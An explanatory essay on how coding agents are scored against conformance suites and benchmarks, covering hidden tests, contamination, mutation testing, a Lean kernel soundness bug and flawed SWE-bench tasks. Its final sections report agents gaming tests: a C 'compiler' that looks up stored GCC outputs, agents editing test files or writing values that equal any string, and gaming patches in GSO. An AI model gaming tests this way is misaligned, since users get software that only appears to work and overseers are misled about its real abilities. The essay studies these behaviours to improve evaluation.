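Gpt-5.2-codex has the best average mainly because of the JavaScript interpreter, where it passed 604 of 618 tests and gpt-5.3-codex passed 108. Opus 4.6 passed the most tests in total because it was the only one of the four to pass the whole HTML suite, which has more than half of the tests in this group. Its Python interpreter passed none of 653 tests. After five hours of work and 17,000 lines of code, the zero looks more like the result of one fatal fault than of 653 separate ones.

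Counting completed tasks seems closest to what a user wants, and Yang and colleagues defend it by arguing that a single failed test can point to a fundamental flaw. But the failure can also be minor. Opus 4.6 failed the task for YAML, a format for configuration files, by one test in 345, and gpt-5.2-codex failed the logic solver by seven in 4,312. Most people would rather have either program than nothing. Zhang and colleagues found many such near-misses, so the number of completed tasks depends heavily on the last few odd cases in each standard. Pass rates depend on how many tests each task happens to have. It makes sense to publish both measures, along with the results for each task.

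### Why the exam scores are lower

The gap between Bun's 100% and ProgramBench's zero is probably partly because agents do well when they can see the tests and badly when they can't, but the two also differ enormously in effort. Opus 4.7 used an average of $3.81 per task on ProgramBench. Carlini spent about 5,000 times as much on his C compiler, and one of the ProgramBench tasks, tinycc, is also a C compiler, though a small one. He also had 16 agents and a harness that he kept improving, while Yang and colleagues used a single agent with a deliberately basic set of tools.

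ProgramBench's limits of six hours and 1,000 steps rarely stopped the agents, which chose to hand in their work in 98.1% of runs. GPT 5.4 averaged only 16 calls to the model per task and typically wrote almost the whole program in one go. It could have kept comparing its program with the original on new inputs, but it had no failing test to show that the program was unfinished. On SWE-AGI, where agents find out when a submission fails, gpt-5.2-codex worked on the JavaScript interpreter for more than 42 hours. So ProgramBench partly measures how soon an agent decides that it is done. Running the same tasks on the same budget, with and without visible tests, would separate this from ability, but neither benchmark did so.

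SWE-AGI's HTML task is the closest benchmark equivalent to JustHTML. Opus 4.6 could see only a tenth of the 8,221 tests, but passed all of them after 12.5 hours. Gpt-5.3-codex passed 86.2%, gpt-5.2-codex 78.4% and Opus 4.5 56.5%. Opus 4.6's result is impressive and, on its face, shows that an agent can write a complete HTML parser mostly from the standard.

However, SWE-AGI allows web searches. About 300 of the 2,179 actions that Opus 4.6 took on this task went to outside resources, while gpt-5.2-codex and Opus 4.5 used none. The published categories don't show what Opus 4.6 looked up, which may have been only the MoonBit manual. But html5lib-tests is public, and if the hidden tests came from there, Opus 4.6 could have found them by searching. In October, Willison reported that Opus 5.5 had apparently found and used a 15-year-old set of processor tests by itself while building an emulator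 of an old Nintendo console. But Opus 4.6 spent an even larger share of its actions on outside resources in the task for TOML, another configuration format, and failed it, so searching did not guarantee success.

### What the models had probably seen before

The HTML standard, html5lib-tests, several finished parsers, and GCC and its tests have been on the public web for years. Language models are trained on large amounts of public text and code, so the models in these projects had probably seen most of this material in training. Researchers call it contamination when the answers to a test are in the training data.

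It is fine for a model to have learned the standard in training, since an engineer would be expected to know it. It is worse if the model saw the tests, because a model that remembers their expected outcomes isn't really facing hidden tests. The most serious problem is if it saw finished programs, because it may be reproducing other people's solution more or less from memory. Carlini calls his compiler a "clean-room" implementation because the agents had no internet access. The phrase normally means that the builders have never seen the code they are replacing, which nobody can guarantee for a model trained on public code. He mentions test suites and programs to compile but no copy of the C standard, so much of what the agents knew about C must have come from training.

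How much this matters depends on what someone wants from the result. A developer who needs an HTML parser in Swift can use it wherever the ideas came from, though Willison has raised legal and ethical questions about this kind of porting. Someone who wants to know whether agents could build a new kind of program learns much less from another HTML parser.

Ports offer one good reply to the objection that an agent may be reciting code from its training data. The old code is already in front of the agent, so remembering it is no advantage, and the new version can't have been in the training data because nobody had written it. Kling's port is the clearest case, because an agent reciting some other JavaScript engine from memory would not have produced the same bytecode as Ladybird's C++ code, down to the choice of registers. The same reasoning applies to Bun's port, which is 20 times the size.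 Ports can't show whether an agent could have designed the program, because people had already designed it.

Writing in a new language is weaker evidence that an agent isn't reusing remembered code. Zhang and colleagues chose MoonBit because it is largely absent from training data, so that agents would have to reason rather than retrieve. This rules out copying code word for word, but an agent could still remember how an HTML parser in Rust handles a stray closing tag and write the same steps in MoonBit. Agents are good at translating between languages, as Willison's 4.5-hour port of JustHTML shows. The same doubt applies to the Lean kernel that an agent wrote in Vow, another new language.

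Yang and colleagues tested this directly by running ProgramBench again and forbidding the agents to use the original program's language, which should hurt any model that relies on remembered code. Scores for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 fell noticeably, those of the three GPT models rose by 4.2%, and the rest hardly changed. The result is hard to interpret because the agents had already picked a different language in half of the ordinary runs, so the new rule changed nothing there. The rule also pushed more of them towards Python, which may suit them better. The drop for the two Opus models is consistent with some reliance on memory, but they may also write worse programs in their second choice of language.

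There is better evidence that memorization isn't enough to reproduce a program. SQLite, FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter are among the most widely copied programs, and no model could reproduce any of them. The ProgramBench solutions that passed at least 75% of their tests had a median length of 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals, so they were not copies of the source. Carlini has given the same compiler task to each model in the Claude 4 series. The early models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5's compiler could pass large test suites but not compile any large project, and Opus 4.6's compiled Linux. All of these models had presumably been trained on GCC's source. Newer models may have memorized more of their training data, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

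Mistakes in a program can also be evidence of how it was written. In January 2026 the company Cursor had hundreds of agents write a web browser from scratch in about a week. Willison compiled it and found that it displayed the Google home page mostly correctly, but with a huge plus sign near the search button. He argued that such obvious glitches showed the agents had not simply wrapped an existing browser engine. The agents could still have relied on what they remembered of other engines when designing their own.

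A cleaner test would use a substantial specification and matching tests, both written after the model's training data was collected. The closest example here is whenwords, the library without code, from January 2026. But turning a time into a phrase like "3 hours ago" is a small job, and many older libraries already do it.

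## What a passed suite leaves untested

Suppose an agent has built an HTML parser that passes every test in a good suite, without anyone gaming the score. Deciding to use the parser in a product because of that score assumes that passing the tests means it follows the specification, and that following the specification makes it fit for use.

A program can pass a conformance suite and still violate the specification, either because it fails on an input that the suite doesn't include or because a test has the wrong expected outcome. Even a program that meets the specification may lack something users need that the specification doesn't cover, such as speed.

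### Planting faults to see what a suite catches

The number of possible web pages is unlimited, so a suite can only sample them, and the number of tests is a poor measure of how good the sample is. Mutation testing is a more direct measure. A tester makes many copies of a correct program, plants one small fault in each and runs the suite on them. If a test fails on a copy, the suite has caught that fault. The faulty copies are called mutants, and the share that the suite catches is its mutation score.

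Three mutants of the leap-year function from the first section give a small example. Mutant A classifies every year as a leap year, mutant B every year divisible by four, and mutant C every year divisible by four except century years.

| Year tested | Correct answer | Mutant A | Mutant B | Mutant C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | no | **yes** | no | no |
| 2024 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 1900 | no | **yes** | **yes** | no |
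| 2000 | yes | yes | yes | **no** |

A suite with only the first two tests catches A but misses B and C, so its mutation score is one in three. Adding a thousand more tests of ordinary years would not raise the score. Adding a test for 1900 catches B, and adding one for 2000 catches C.

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) used this method to measure how well coding agents write test suites. It kept 165 of ProgramBench's 200 programs. For each one, an agent wrote a detailed specification from the existing tests, and other agents planted an average of 74 faults, each breaking a single requirement. The agents being tested then received only the specification and had to write a complete suite. A test counted only if it passed on the original program, so a suite that failed everything would score zero.

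Claude Opus 5 wrote the best suites, which caught 55.5% of the faults. GPT-6 Astra's caught 50.1%, and those of the other four models caught less than 40%. Misreading the specification doesn't explain the missed faults. About 96% of Opus 5's tests passed on the original program, and programs it wrote from the same specifications passed 92% of the reference tests.

A suite can miss a fault because it lacks the input that triggers it, or because it includes that input but checks the output too loosely. The search command in ast-grep, a tool that searches source code for patterns, should accept several files, but one copy with a planted fault ignores the second. Opus 5 caught this with a two-file test, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with only one file. Another faulty copy produces a script for the wrong command shell. Opus 5's test requested that script but checked only that it was long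 and mentioned some commands, so the wrong script passed.

Larger suites caught more faults, but only up to a point. Sol's suites were about a fifth the size of the reference suites. Opus 5's were only 9% smaller than the reference suites but still missed nearly half of the faults. Adding Sol's and Gemini 3.8 Flash's suites to Opus 5's caught only a tenth of the faults that Opus 5's had missed. Egashira and colleagues also let Sol run the original program while it wrote tests, which raised its mutation score only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Since Sol could now look up the right answers, its difficulty was evidently choosing what to test.

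The 55.5% doesn't estimate how many ordinary bugs such a suite would catch, because the benchmark is weighted towards narrow faults. Of its faults, 73% make exactly one reference test fail, whereas many real bugs break several things at once. Egashira and colleagues also kept only faults that the reference suites catch, so the benchmark can't reveal gaps in those suites. The 55.5% is weak evidence about html5lib-tests, which people wrote and have used for years. It matters most for projects where an agent writes both the program and its tests.

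For a given mutation score, a pass is weaker evidence of correctness if the builder had the tests. Suppose a suite catches each fault with 55% probability, independently of the others. If the builder never saw the tests, a program with five faults would pass the whole suite less than 2% of the time, so a pass is good evidence that few faults remain, even with this mediocre suite. But a builder who can run the tests will fix whatever they catch. A program that started with 100 faults would then pass with about 45 of them still in it.

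### A false proof that the official Lean kernel accepted

In July 2026, Lean's official kernel turned out to accept a proof of `False`, the kind of mistake that counts most in the Arena's ranking.

The fault was in how the kernel handled types that refer to themselves inside another type. For example, a programmer can define a tree as a node that holds a list of trees. To check such a definition, the kernel builds a helper type that stands in for "list of trees". When a container type took an extra argument that its contents never used, the helper type omitted that argument, so the kernel never checked it. Anyone could put a malformed expression there and then prove `False`.

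Lean's front end does check the argument, so only a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel could trigger the fault. That is probably why it lasted. The official kernel can check all of mathlib, but ordinary proofs go through the front end first, so another hundred million lines of them would have been no more likely to expose the fault.

The developers published a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length on a discussion site in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a supposed AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. The developers had a fix within an hour, and Breitner reviewed it. In that day's release note, Lean (2026) warned that the bug also affected comparator, the tool the project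 recommends for checking proofs from people who might be dishonest.

Kumar's proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the independent checker written in Rust. Nanoda did check the argument that the official kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug, which Jeremy Chen had recently reported, made the old version accept Kumar's malformed expression. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that models had become good enough to find such bugs. Another release note provides some support for this, since it credits Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol with finding a different kernel fault, fixed on 22 July (Lean, 2026).

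A June presentation by Lean (2026) argues for having several kernels because a disagreement between two of them exposes a bug that neither would catch alone. In July, the official kernel and an old version of nanoda both accepted a false proof, each because of a different bug, so there was no disagreement to expose the problem. In the postmortem, the developers argue that a second kernel is still worthwhile because the false proof needed both bugs, and that users should keep both kernels up to date. That argument is reasonable for honest mistakes, which are unlikely to hit two unrelated bugs at once, but it is less reassuring against somebody who can look for both bugs and build one proof around them.

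A second checker also adds less if its code comes from the first. Lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel because its code for these types is a port of the official code. According to the Lean Kernel Arena, lean4lean isn't really an independent implementation.

The Arena has since added a test for the bug. Among the 19 checkers listed in Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, an older official kernel, version 4.28.0, accepts the false proof and the repaired one rejects it. While the fix was being discussed, Arthur Adjedj pointed out that it didn't cover a related kind of definition. Nobody knew how to derive `False` from such a definition, so the organisers let checkers either accept or reject it, as Lean's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"* explains. The official kernel accepted these definitions at first, but Lean (2026) changed it to reject them in the release of 21 August, so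 the specification had a gap there too.

People found more faults once they were looking for them. The notes for Lean's 10 August release (Lean, 2026) list three more soundness bugs (bugs that could let a false proof through), in addition to the two from July. One of these three also affected comparator.

People now rely heavily on this kernel. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. No human could read it all. The organisation that develops Lean ran its checker on the proof and declared "full confidence" in it.

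### Tests that are wrong themselves

No test had caught the Lean bug. Sometimes the test itself is at fault. Scores are too high when a weak test passes a wrong program, and too low when an overly strict test fails a correct one.

Much of the evidence on this comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from the history of open-source projects. An agent receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and writes a patch, or change to the code, to fix it. The benchmark then runs tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix, and the patch counts as working if it passes. As with a conformance suite, a pass is taken as evidence that the software works, although SWE-bench isn't a conformance suite itself because each set of tests belongs to one project.

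To find weak tests, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, had a language model write extra tests, ran them on both the developers' patch and the agents' patches, and inspected the cases where the two patches behaved differently. They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests and 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as correct. Correcting these results changed the rank of 40.9% of leaderboard entries for SWE-bench Lite (300 tasks) and 24.4% for SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks).

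In one task, a function that fits curves to pairs of numbers must handle missing values. The original test removed both numbers from the same pairs. One agent's patch dropped the missing values from each column separately, which works as long as both columns lose the same number. When Yu and colleagues removed a number from only one column, the columns had different lengths and the function stopped with an error.

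The harness also searched the printed log to find which tests had passed, and it misread entries that ran over two lines. In one case it recorded a line of description, "Regression for #9362", as the name of a test. With a repaired log reader, Yu and colleagues found 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified that the old reader had accepted.

OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen the tasks in SWE-bench Verified for overly specific tests and vague descriptions, both of which make correct patches fail. The screening wasn't aimed at weak tests, which let incorrect patches pass, and Yu and colleagues found them in 26 of the 500 tasks.

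OpenAI later recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. The audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Agents then examined each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A separate review of each task by five software engineers found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

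One broken task is to write a function that prints entries from a table of contents. The examples in the instructions have one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly will fail. In other tasks, correct patches fail because the tests check for details that aren't in the instructions.

The audit probably provides better evidence about strict tests than about weak ones, because its filter drew partly on records of failed attempts, and weak tests produce passes. Weak tests were the engineers' most common choice of main problem for 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Nobody gave the 445 unflagged tasks the same scrutiny. OpenAI also has an interest in blaming the tests, since its own models are scored on them, though in this case it had to retract its own advice.

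The best models had scored 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 75 broken ones. Some of these passes may be incomplete patches that weak tests didn't catch. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the developers' patch from its training data.

Running the suite on programs known to be wrong, as in mutation testing, reveals tests that are too weak, and running it on correct programs written by different people reveals tests that are too strict. An average score can look reasonable even when both kinds of error are common, because weak tests raise it and strict tests lower it. A strict test does more harm if the builder can see it, because the builder may break a correct program to pass it.

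### The trouble with a single reference solution

SWE-bench takes its tests from the developers' own fix, so a patch may need the same functions, with the same names and arguments, to pass. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this penalises agents for solving the problem in another way. The researchers work at the company Tessl and have built their own system for coordinating coding agents. They think such grading is fair only if the task is specified so tightly that the agent has no real choice, and that most software work isn't like that. Developers often ask an agent to design the interface or choose between several structures.

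Wang and colleagues found that 29.6% of the patches that passed SWE-bench behaved differently from the developers' patch, and 7.8% failed tests the developers had written. Only the second figure is clearly a failure rate, because a difference in behaviour may be a bug or an equally good choice where the task left one open. Yu and colleagues also judged patches against the developers' patch, so they had to review each difference by hand.

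Gorinova and colleagues prefer tests that any correct solution can pass. If a benchmark keeps one reference solution, they want the benchmark to specify which of that solution's behaviours are required and which are incidental. Conformance suites have done much of this for decades.

A suite recorded from one program can test details of that program's code as well as its behaviour. Egashira and colleagues found tests in ProgramBench that required a crash at a particular line of the original source code, which a rewritten program could hardly reproduce, although Gorinova and colleagues praise the benchmark for testing only behaviour. ProgramBench requires every test to pass, so one such test makes a task practically impossible. These tests don't explain why all nine models scored zero, though, because Egashira and colleagues had to make manual corrections of any kind for only 34 of their 165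 programs.

### Code that passes but isn't ready to use

Even if the tests are complete and correct, and the program does everything the specification says, it may still be slow or, like Carlini's compiler, produce inefficient machine code. It may be insecure, because a parser can build the right tree for every page in the suite and still take hours on one that an attacker designed to slow it down. Its code may also be so tangled that nobody can safely change it.

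An experiment from August 2025 shows how much work can remain after the tests pass. Researchers gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis, to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Experienced maintainers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent couldn't see the tests the maintainers had written for their own solutions, and it passed them in 38% of its attempts.

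The researchers then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke the project's formatting or typing rules, and one still got the core function wrong. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix each of these four, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on the whole task.

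The figures are a poor guide to current agents. Four patches is a very small sample, the model is old, and both projects have unusually high standards. The reviewers also weren't the original maintainers, and they called their time estimates rough. But faults in documentation and style were about as common in patches that passed the tests as in those that failed, which makes sense because the tests didn't check for them.

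Gorinova and colleagues cite larger studies with similar findings. Whitfill and colleagues found that maintainers would not merge many of the patches that pass SWE-bench. Li and colleagues tracked 456,000 contributions by agents to 61,000 real projects. The projects accepted between 35% and 64% of them, while leading agents were scoring above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison is loose because the tasks were different and people reject contributions for many reasons, such as no longer wanting the feature.

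*SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests maintainability with 36 problems split into 196 stages. At each new stage of a problem, the agent has to extend the program it wrote earlier. The problems specify only the program's external behavior, so the agent makes all the design decisions. No agent completed a whole problem, and the best one solved 14.8% of the stages.

The benchmark also measures two signs of decay: how much the complexity is concentrated in a few places, and how much of the code is redundant. Both grew faster in the agents' programs than in a sample of Python projects maintained by people. Telling the agents to write cleaner code improved the first version but didn't stop the code from decaying in later ones. These results date from March 2026, and newer models may well do better.

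Most conformance scores can't show this kind of decay, because the specification doesn't change while the agent works. A badly organised program can get the same 100% as a well-organised one. The difference appears when the standard changes and somebody has to work out which of six near-copies of a function to edit.

### Why people still use the scores

Having people read the code instead of running a suite is expensive, and readers disagree. OpenAI paid for five engineers to review each suspicious task, and they agreed with the agents on the kind of fault in only 74% of cases. A suite takes little effort to rerun after every change to the program, and it gives the same result whoever runs it, apart from the occasional unstable test.

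The code's style and authorship also don't affect the verdict, whereas a maintainer may reject a patch for its formatting or because an AI wrote it. A failed test is hard to dispute because it consists of an input, an expected outcome and what the program produced. An entrant who thinks the test is wrong can cite the relevant passage in the specification, and if the objection holds, the organisers can correct the test for everyone.

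Suites also preserve what people learn. A reviewer who finds a bug helps fix one program, but a test for that bug checks every later program too. The Arena added the false proof from July, so any new checker with the same fault will fail publicly. But bad tests also stay in the suite, and they fail correct programs until somebody notices.

A suite can be extended to test some of what it leaves out. A time limit catches slow programs, and the Arena's mathlib test partly relies on one. Hostile inputs can test some aspects of security. Maintainability is harder to test because it depends on changes that nobody has asked for yet.

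A high score is most informative for software that turns one input into one output under a detailed, settled specification. Parsers for formats such as CSV, TOML and HTML fit this description well. Their output is easy to compare, users mostly want it to be correct, and the tests can be tried out on several independent implementations. Compilers fit less well because a specification may not state how fast the compiled program must run, and the number of programs a compiler could be given is enormous. In a browser or a database, much of the difficulty comes from how the parts interact over time, and short tests cover little of that.

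People also use proof checkers on proofs that somebody may have built to deceive the checker. A pass rate of 99.9% isn't nearly good enough for that purpose, because an attacker needs only one fault and can choose the input that reaches it. Proof checkers otherwise seem ideal for scoring by conformance suite, since they are small and usually answer yes or no.

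## Hardcoded outputs and fitting the visible tests

An agent can make a failing test pass by working out the rule behind it or by hardcoding, which means writing the test's expected answer into the program. Most programs that do well only on the visible tests fall somewhere in the wide range between a program made of stored answers and a correct one.

### Four functions that pass the same four tests

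The leap-year function is small enough to show the whole range. Suppose the visible tests are the years 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000. These Python functions all pass them (`year % 4` is the remainder after dividing by 4):

```python
def table(year):        # stored answers
    return {2023: False, 2024: True, 1900: False, 2000: True}.get(year)

def branch(year):       # a special case for one awkward test
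    if year == 1900:
        return False
    return year % 4 == 0

def narrow_rule(year):  # a rule that happens to fit the tested years
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 1000 == 0)

def general(year):      # the actual rule
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

Four held-out years separate them, though not completely:

| Function | Visible tests | 2025 | 2028 | 2100 | 2400 | Held-out pass rate |
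|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `table` | 4 of 4 | no answer | no answer | no answer | no answer | 0% |
| `branch` | 4 of 4 | right | right | **wrong** | right | 75% |
| `narrow_rule` | 4 of 4 | right | right | right | **wrong** | 75% |
| `general` | 4 of 4 | right | right | right | right | 100% |

A reviewer would probably call `branch` hardcoding, because it names a test year, and `narrow_rule` a mistake, but their scores don't show the difference. Somebody who half remembers the calendar rules could write `narrow_rule` in good faith, but an agent that tried numbers until the tests passed could also arrive at it. `branch` is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, so it would pass any held-out tests drawn from recent years.

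### When a stored answer is fine

A stored table of answers or a branch for one specific input can be a legitimate part of a program. The HTML standard lists more than 2,000 named character codes, such as `&eacute;` for é, and every parser has to store the list because no formula produces them. The standard also requires parsers to treat a stray `</br>` as if it were `<br>`, so code that checks for exactly that input is following the standard.

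A line of code is fitted to the test if the programmer would have had no reason to write it had the test used a different example. The check `year == 1900` is fitted in this way, because a test of 1800 would have produced a different line. An entry for `&eacute;` is not, because the HTML standard lists it whether or not anyone tests it.

A cache, which saves results so that the program needn't compute them twice, passes the same check if the program also has the code to compute them. Deleting the cache makes the program slower, but its answers are still right. A cache that ships already filled with the test answers, in a program that has no code to compute them, is a table of hardcoded outputs.

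Fixing a program because one test failed is ordinary work, and it was nearly all that Stenström's agent did on JustHTML. Such a fix is hardcoding only if it makes the test pass without correcting the behavior the test is meant to check.

### Working out a held-out gap

Reading every line for suspicious branches is slow, so people usually compare pass rates. The program in the first section's example passed 95% of the visible tests and 80% of the held-out ones, a gap of 15 points. Suppose there were 200 tests of each kind. If both sets are random samples of the tests that somebody could write from the specification, the standard error of the gap (the typical size of the error due to chance) is

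√(0.95 × 0.05 / 200 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 200) ≈ 0.032,

or about 3.2 points. Two standard errors either side gives a range of roughly 9 to 21 points, so luck is a poor explanation for this gap.

That calculation treats the tests as independent, which they seldom are. Tests often come in groups that exercise the same code and pass or fail together, like the Lean Kernel Arena's five near-identical tests of type levels. If each group has *m* tests, and results within a group have correlation *ρ* (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3 and the standard error rises to 5.6 points. The range is then about 4 to 26 points, so there is still a gap, but its size is very uncertain.

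A real gap between visible and held-out scores can also arise without gaming. Imagine two agents whose HTML parsers each pass 80% of both sets of tests. One agent stores the expected trees for 30 of the visible tests it fails. The other implements the rules behind the same 30 tests properly, but the held-out tests it fails depend on other obscure rules. Both parsers now score 95% on the visible tests and 80% on the held-out ones. The second agent has done nothing wrong, and its parser follows the standard better than before. The gap correctly shows that the visible score overstates how complete both parsers are, but it can't show which agent cheated.

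### Thirty programs, from a JSON parser to a kernel

A 2026 benchmark measures gaming, which AI researchers usually call reward hacking, by the held-out gap on 30 programs that agents write from scratch. The programs range from a parser for the JSON data format, with a reference implementation of about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel of 110,000 lines. The others include a spreadsheet, a Game Boy emulator, an SQL database and a C compiler.

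The agent receives a written specification and the visible tests, which check one feature at a time. The held-out tests combine those features, as real use would. The roughly 2,000 runs used gpt-5.2-codex in OpenAI's Codex, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, and various other models in the open-source tool OpenCode. An outer program had the agent write successive versions, scored them on the visible tests, and used the scores to decide what to build on. The choice among three such search methods mattered less than the choice of model.

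Every leading agent got close to full marks on the visible tests but scored lower on the held-out tests. Weaker models had similar visible scores but did much worse on the held-out tests. The gap between the two scores also grew by an average of 28 points for each tenfold increase in lines of code. Size may not be the whole reason, because the tasks also differ in programming language. Seven of the nine smallest are in Python, while eight of the nine largest are in C and the other is in Go. Some gaps also rest on very few tests. The SQL database has 11 held-out tests, so each one changes its score by about 9 points.

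In the most blatant case, Codex built a C "compiler" that does not compile its input. The agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, which was installed on the machine, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The program computes a fingerprint of the source code, looks it up in the table and produces an executable that prints the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

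Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search kept the fake because its visible score was higher. Any search that keeps the version with the best visible score will eventually do the same. If one version in fifty is a fake with a near-perfect score, a search through 100 independent versions has an 87% chance of finding at least one, and will then keep it.

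Blatant fakes were rare, though. The SQL database shows the more common failure. In an SQL query, the JOIN clause combines tables, GROUP BY sorts rows into groups, and HAVING filters the groups. Agents often wrote separate code for each clause, and each piece passed its own tests. But the pieces shared no record of which columns existed, so a query that joined employees to departments and then grouped them by department failed. One such database passed 100% of the visible tests but about 35% of the held-out ones.

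### Does that gap measure cheating?

The researchers argue that it does, because an agent that works from the specification should be able to write a program that passes both sets of tests. But when they inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits and many programs that handled features in isolation or missed edge cases. They say the SQL failure isn't deliberate.

Their test of Carlini's C compiler shows the difficulty more clearly. His agents hadn't built the compiler for this benchmark, so they could not have fitted it to the visible tests. It still passed 97.8% of the 46 visible tests and only 83.3% of the 299 held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The main reason was that 61 of the held-out tests contain invalid programs that the compiler should reject, such as one that calls a two-argument function with three arguments, but it often compiled them without reporting an error.

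The researchers count the compiler's failure to reject invalid code as reward hacking against the GCC torture tests that Carlini's agents worked with, which don't check for this. It is a fault, since the C standard requires a compiler to report such errors. But an agent that makes a compiler handle valid programs correctly is improving the compiler's conformance to the specification rather than faking it.

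The 83.3% is also somewhat inflated, because 150 of the held-out tests came from those same torture tests. If the compiler passed all 150, as the researchers' account implies, it passed only 99 of the other 149, or 66%.

Agents working on the compiler task had a median gap of 55 points, far above 14.5, so harder held-out tests probably don't explain all of it. A low gap isn't necessarily a good result, since some runs had a gap of zero because their compilers didn't work at all.

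The researchers also tried showing agents tests that combine features. On the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work once it knew the work was needed. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly moved, so some of the original gap was evidently due to inability.

Reading the code seems to detect cheating better than comparing scores. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily hardcode the tests or edit the test files. They compared three detection methods (held-out tests, a language model acting as judge and a check for edited files) and verified each against human review. The judge was very good at recognising clear cases, and adding held-out tests improved detection only slightly. However, the problems were small,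 and 50,000 lines of C would be harder to judge.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

The benchmark *ImpossibleBench* avoids the problem of incomplete programs by making the tests contradict the specification. If the task asks for a function that recognises prime numbers and a test requires it to return false for 7, a correct program must fail. The benchmark therefore treats a pass as evidence that the agent exploited the test.

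The tasks come from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and from SWE-bench. In "one-off" tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 changed a single expected value. In "conflicting" tasks, it added a second test that demanded a different result for the same input, so the tests also contradicted each other. On SWE-bench, the researchers dropped any altered test that passed with the original developers' fix or with no fix. Agents were able to read and edit the tests and could submit up to ten times, and after each failed attempt they saw which tests had failed. The standard instructions were to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to edit tests.

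GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. Four other models in the same comparison ranged from 39% to 70%. On the short problems, GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks, perhaps because a wrong expected value is easier to recognise when the whole specification fits on a page. The conflicting tasks show how much the instructions mattered:

| Conflicting tasks | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
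|---|---|---|---|
| Short problems, two loosest prompts | over 85% | over 85% | not given |
| Short problems, strictest prompt | 1% | 33% | not given |
| SWE-bench, looser prompt | 66% | not given | 55% |
| SWE-bench, strict prompt | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| SWE-bench, strict prompt and a way to stop | 9% | 12% | much smaller effect |

The "way to stop" was a phrase an agent could submit to hand the task to a person and end the run immediately.

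The agents did more than store answers. Some programs counted how often a function had been called and gave a different result the second time. When a test required one value to equal two different strings, GPT-5 wrote a new type whose values count as equal to any string. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. Making the test files read-only stopped that but left the other methods available. Hiding the tests brought the pass rate on the impossible tasks close to zero, but also worsened results on the ordinary, possible versions.

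"Impossible" is a little too strong a word for these tasks. One conflicting task concerns an error message in the astronomy library Astropy. The original test requires the message to mention a missing attribute, `random_attr`, and the added test requires it to mention `prop`, the property that tried to access that attribute. A message that mentions both would pass both tests, and users might even find it more helpful. Checking that the original fix fails therefore doesn't prove that every honest fix would. The researchers also noticed that when the tests were hidden, most of the few solutions that passed seemed general enough to handle unexpected tests. A handful of tasks with honest solutions wouldn't explain a rate of 76%, but low rates deserve some caution.

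### Gaming on possible tasks

Agents gamed the tasks in GSO, a benchmark that asks them to speed up existing software without breaking it, even though all of the tasks are possible. A patch succeeds if the software still works correctly and achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speed-up. Shetty and Jain (2025) argue for GSO by raising a common objection to *ImpossibleBench*, that people don't usually ask for impossible things.

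Shetty and Jain audited the patches by giving GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and a list of criteria. They asked it several times whether the agent's patch gamed the benchmark and took the majority verdict. On average, 30% of a model's attempts did. The correctness tests caught only about two in five of these, and the gaming patches that passed made up 18% of attempts. The speed requirement removed most of those, leaving 1% to 5%. Adjusting for the remainder still moved OpenAI's o3 from second place to sixth on the leaderboard.

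Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a real-life `narrow_rule` in a patch to a data library. The library can fetch rows about 100 times faster when their numbers are consecutive, but checking a long list takes time, so the patch checked only the first, middle and last numbers. In the list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4, those are 0, 2 and 4, the same as in a consecutive list, so the library returned row 3 instead of row 7 without warning. The tests used consecutive, reversed and random lists, and a random list almost never has this pattern.

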